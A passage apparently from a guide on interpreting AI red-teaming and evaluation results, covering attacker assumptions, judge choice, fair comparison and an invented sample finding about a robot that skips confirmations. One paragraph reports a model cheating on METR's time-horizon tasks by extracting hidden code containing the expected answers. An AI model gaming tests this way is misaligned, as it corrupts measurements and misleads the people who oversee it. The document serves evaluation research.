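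The 2024 survey found that some researchers assume an attacker can only write prompts, while others let the attacker alter the training data. The choice of judge can also change the result, as it did when people and language models judged Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models.

Even one team can get very different results from a single test. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, and the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

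| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three measurements and considers none of them robust. A reader who saw only one could have drawn a very different conclusion about the model.

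Feffer and colleagues conclude from their 2026 experiment that a success rate is uninterpretable without the instructions behind it. That seems too strong for very large differences. No feature in their results table changed the average by more than about seven percentage points, so such features would hardly explain a gap between 5% and 60%. Their warning is justified for smaller gaps, and differences in attempts, judges and attackers' powers strengthen it.

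To compare two systems fairly, one team should test both with the same instructions, number of attempts and judge. A fixed set of attacks can still favour one system, since attacks developed against one model often fail on another. It is fairer to give the team the same time and tools to attack each system afresh. For robots that model people, the team should also assign participants to the two robots at random. Otherwise, a robot tested by engineers could look safer than one tested by people who had never seen it.

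### A sample finding

The following entry is an invented example about a robot that never asks for confirmation because it estimates a person's error rate at 1%, when the true rate is 10%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The robot carries out mistaken orders without asking for confirmation |
| Component | Human-behaviour model, specifically the estimated chance that a person gives the wrong order |
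| Version | Software 4.2 with factory settings and no retraining during the test |
| Access | Settings and decision logs, with permission to change the estimate. No access to training data |
| Method | 300 first-time users each wrote down which of two tasks they wanted, then gave the robot one order |
| Effort | Three reviewers for ten working days |
| Result | 30 orders (10%) differed from the written choice, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The robot carried out all 30 at once |
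| Steps to reproduce | With the estimate at 1%, write down task A and order task B. The robot starts B immediately. Set the estimate to 10% and repeat. The robot now asks for one confirmation |
| Severity | Low if the user can easily undo the task. High if not, for example if the robot throws away medicine |
| Not tested | Experienced or tired users, and whether people who give a mistaken order also confirm it |
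| Recommendation | Estimate the error rate from user data, and always ask before an irreversible task |
| Developer's response | Accepted the finding and raised the estimate to 10% in version 4.3. Has not yet decided on irreversible tasks. The reviewers have not retested the robot |
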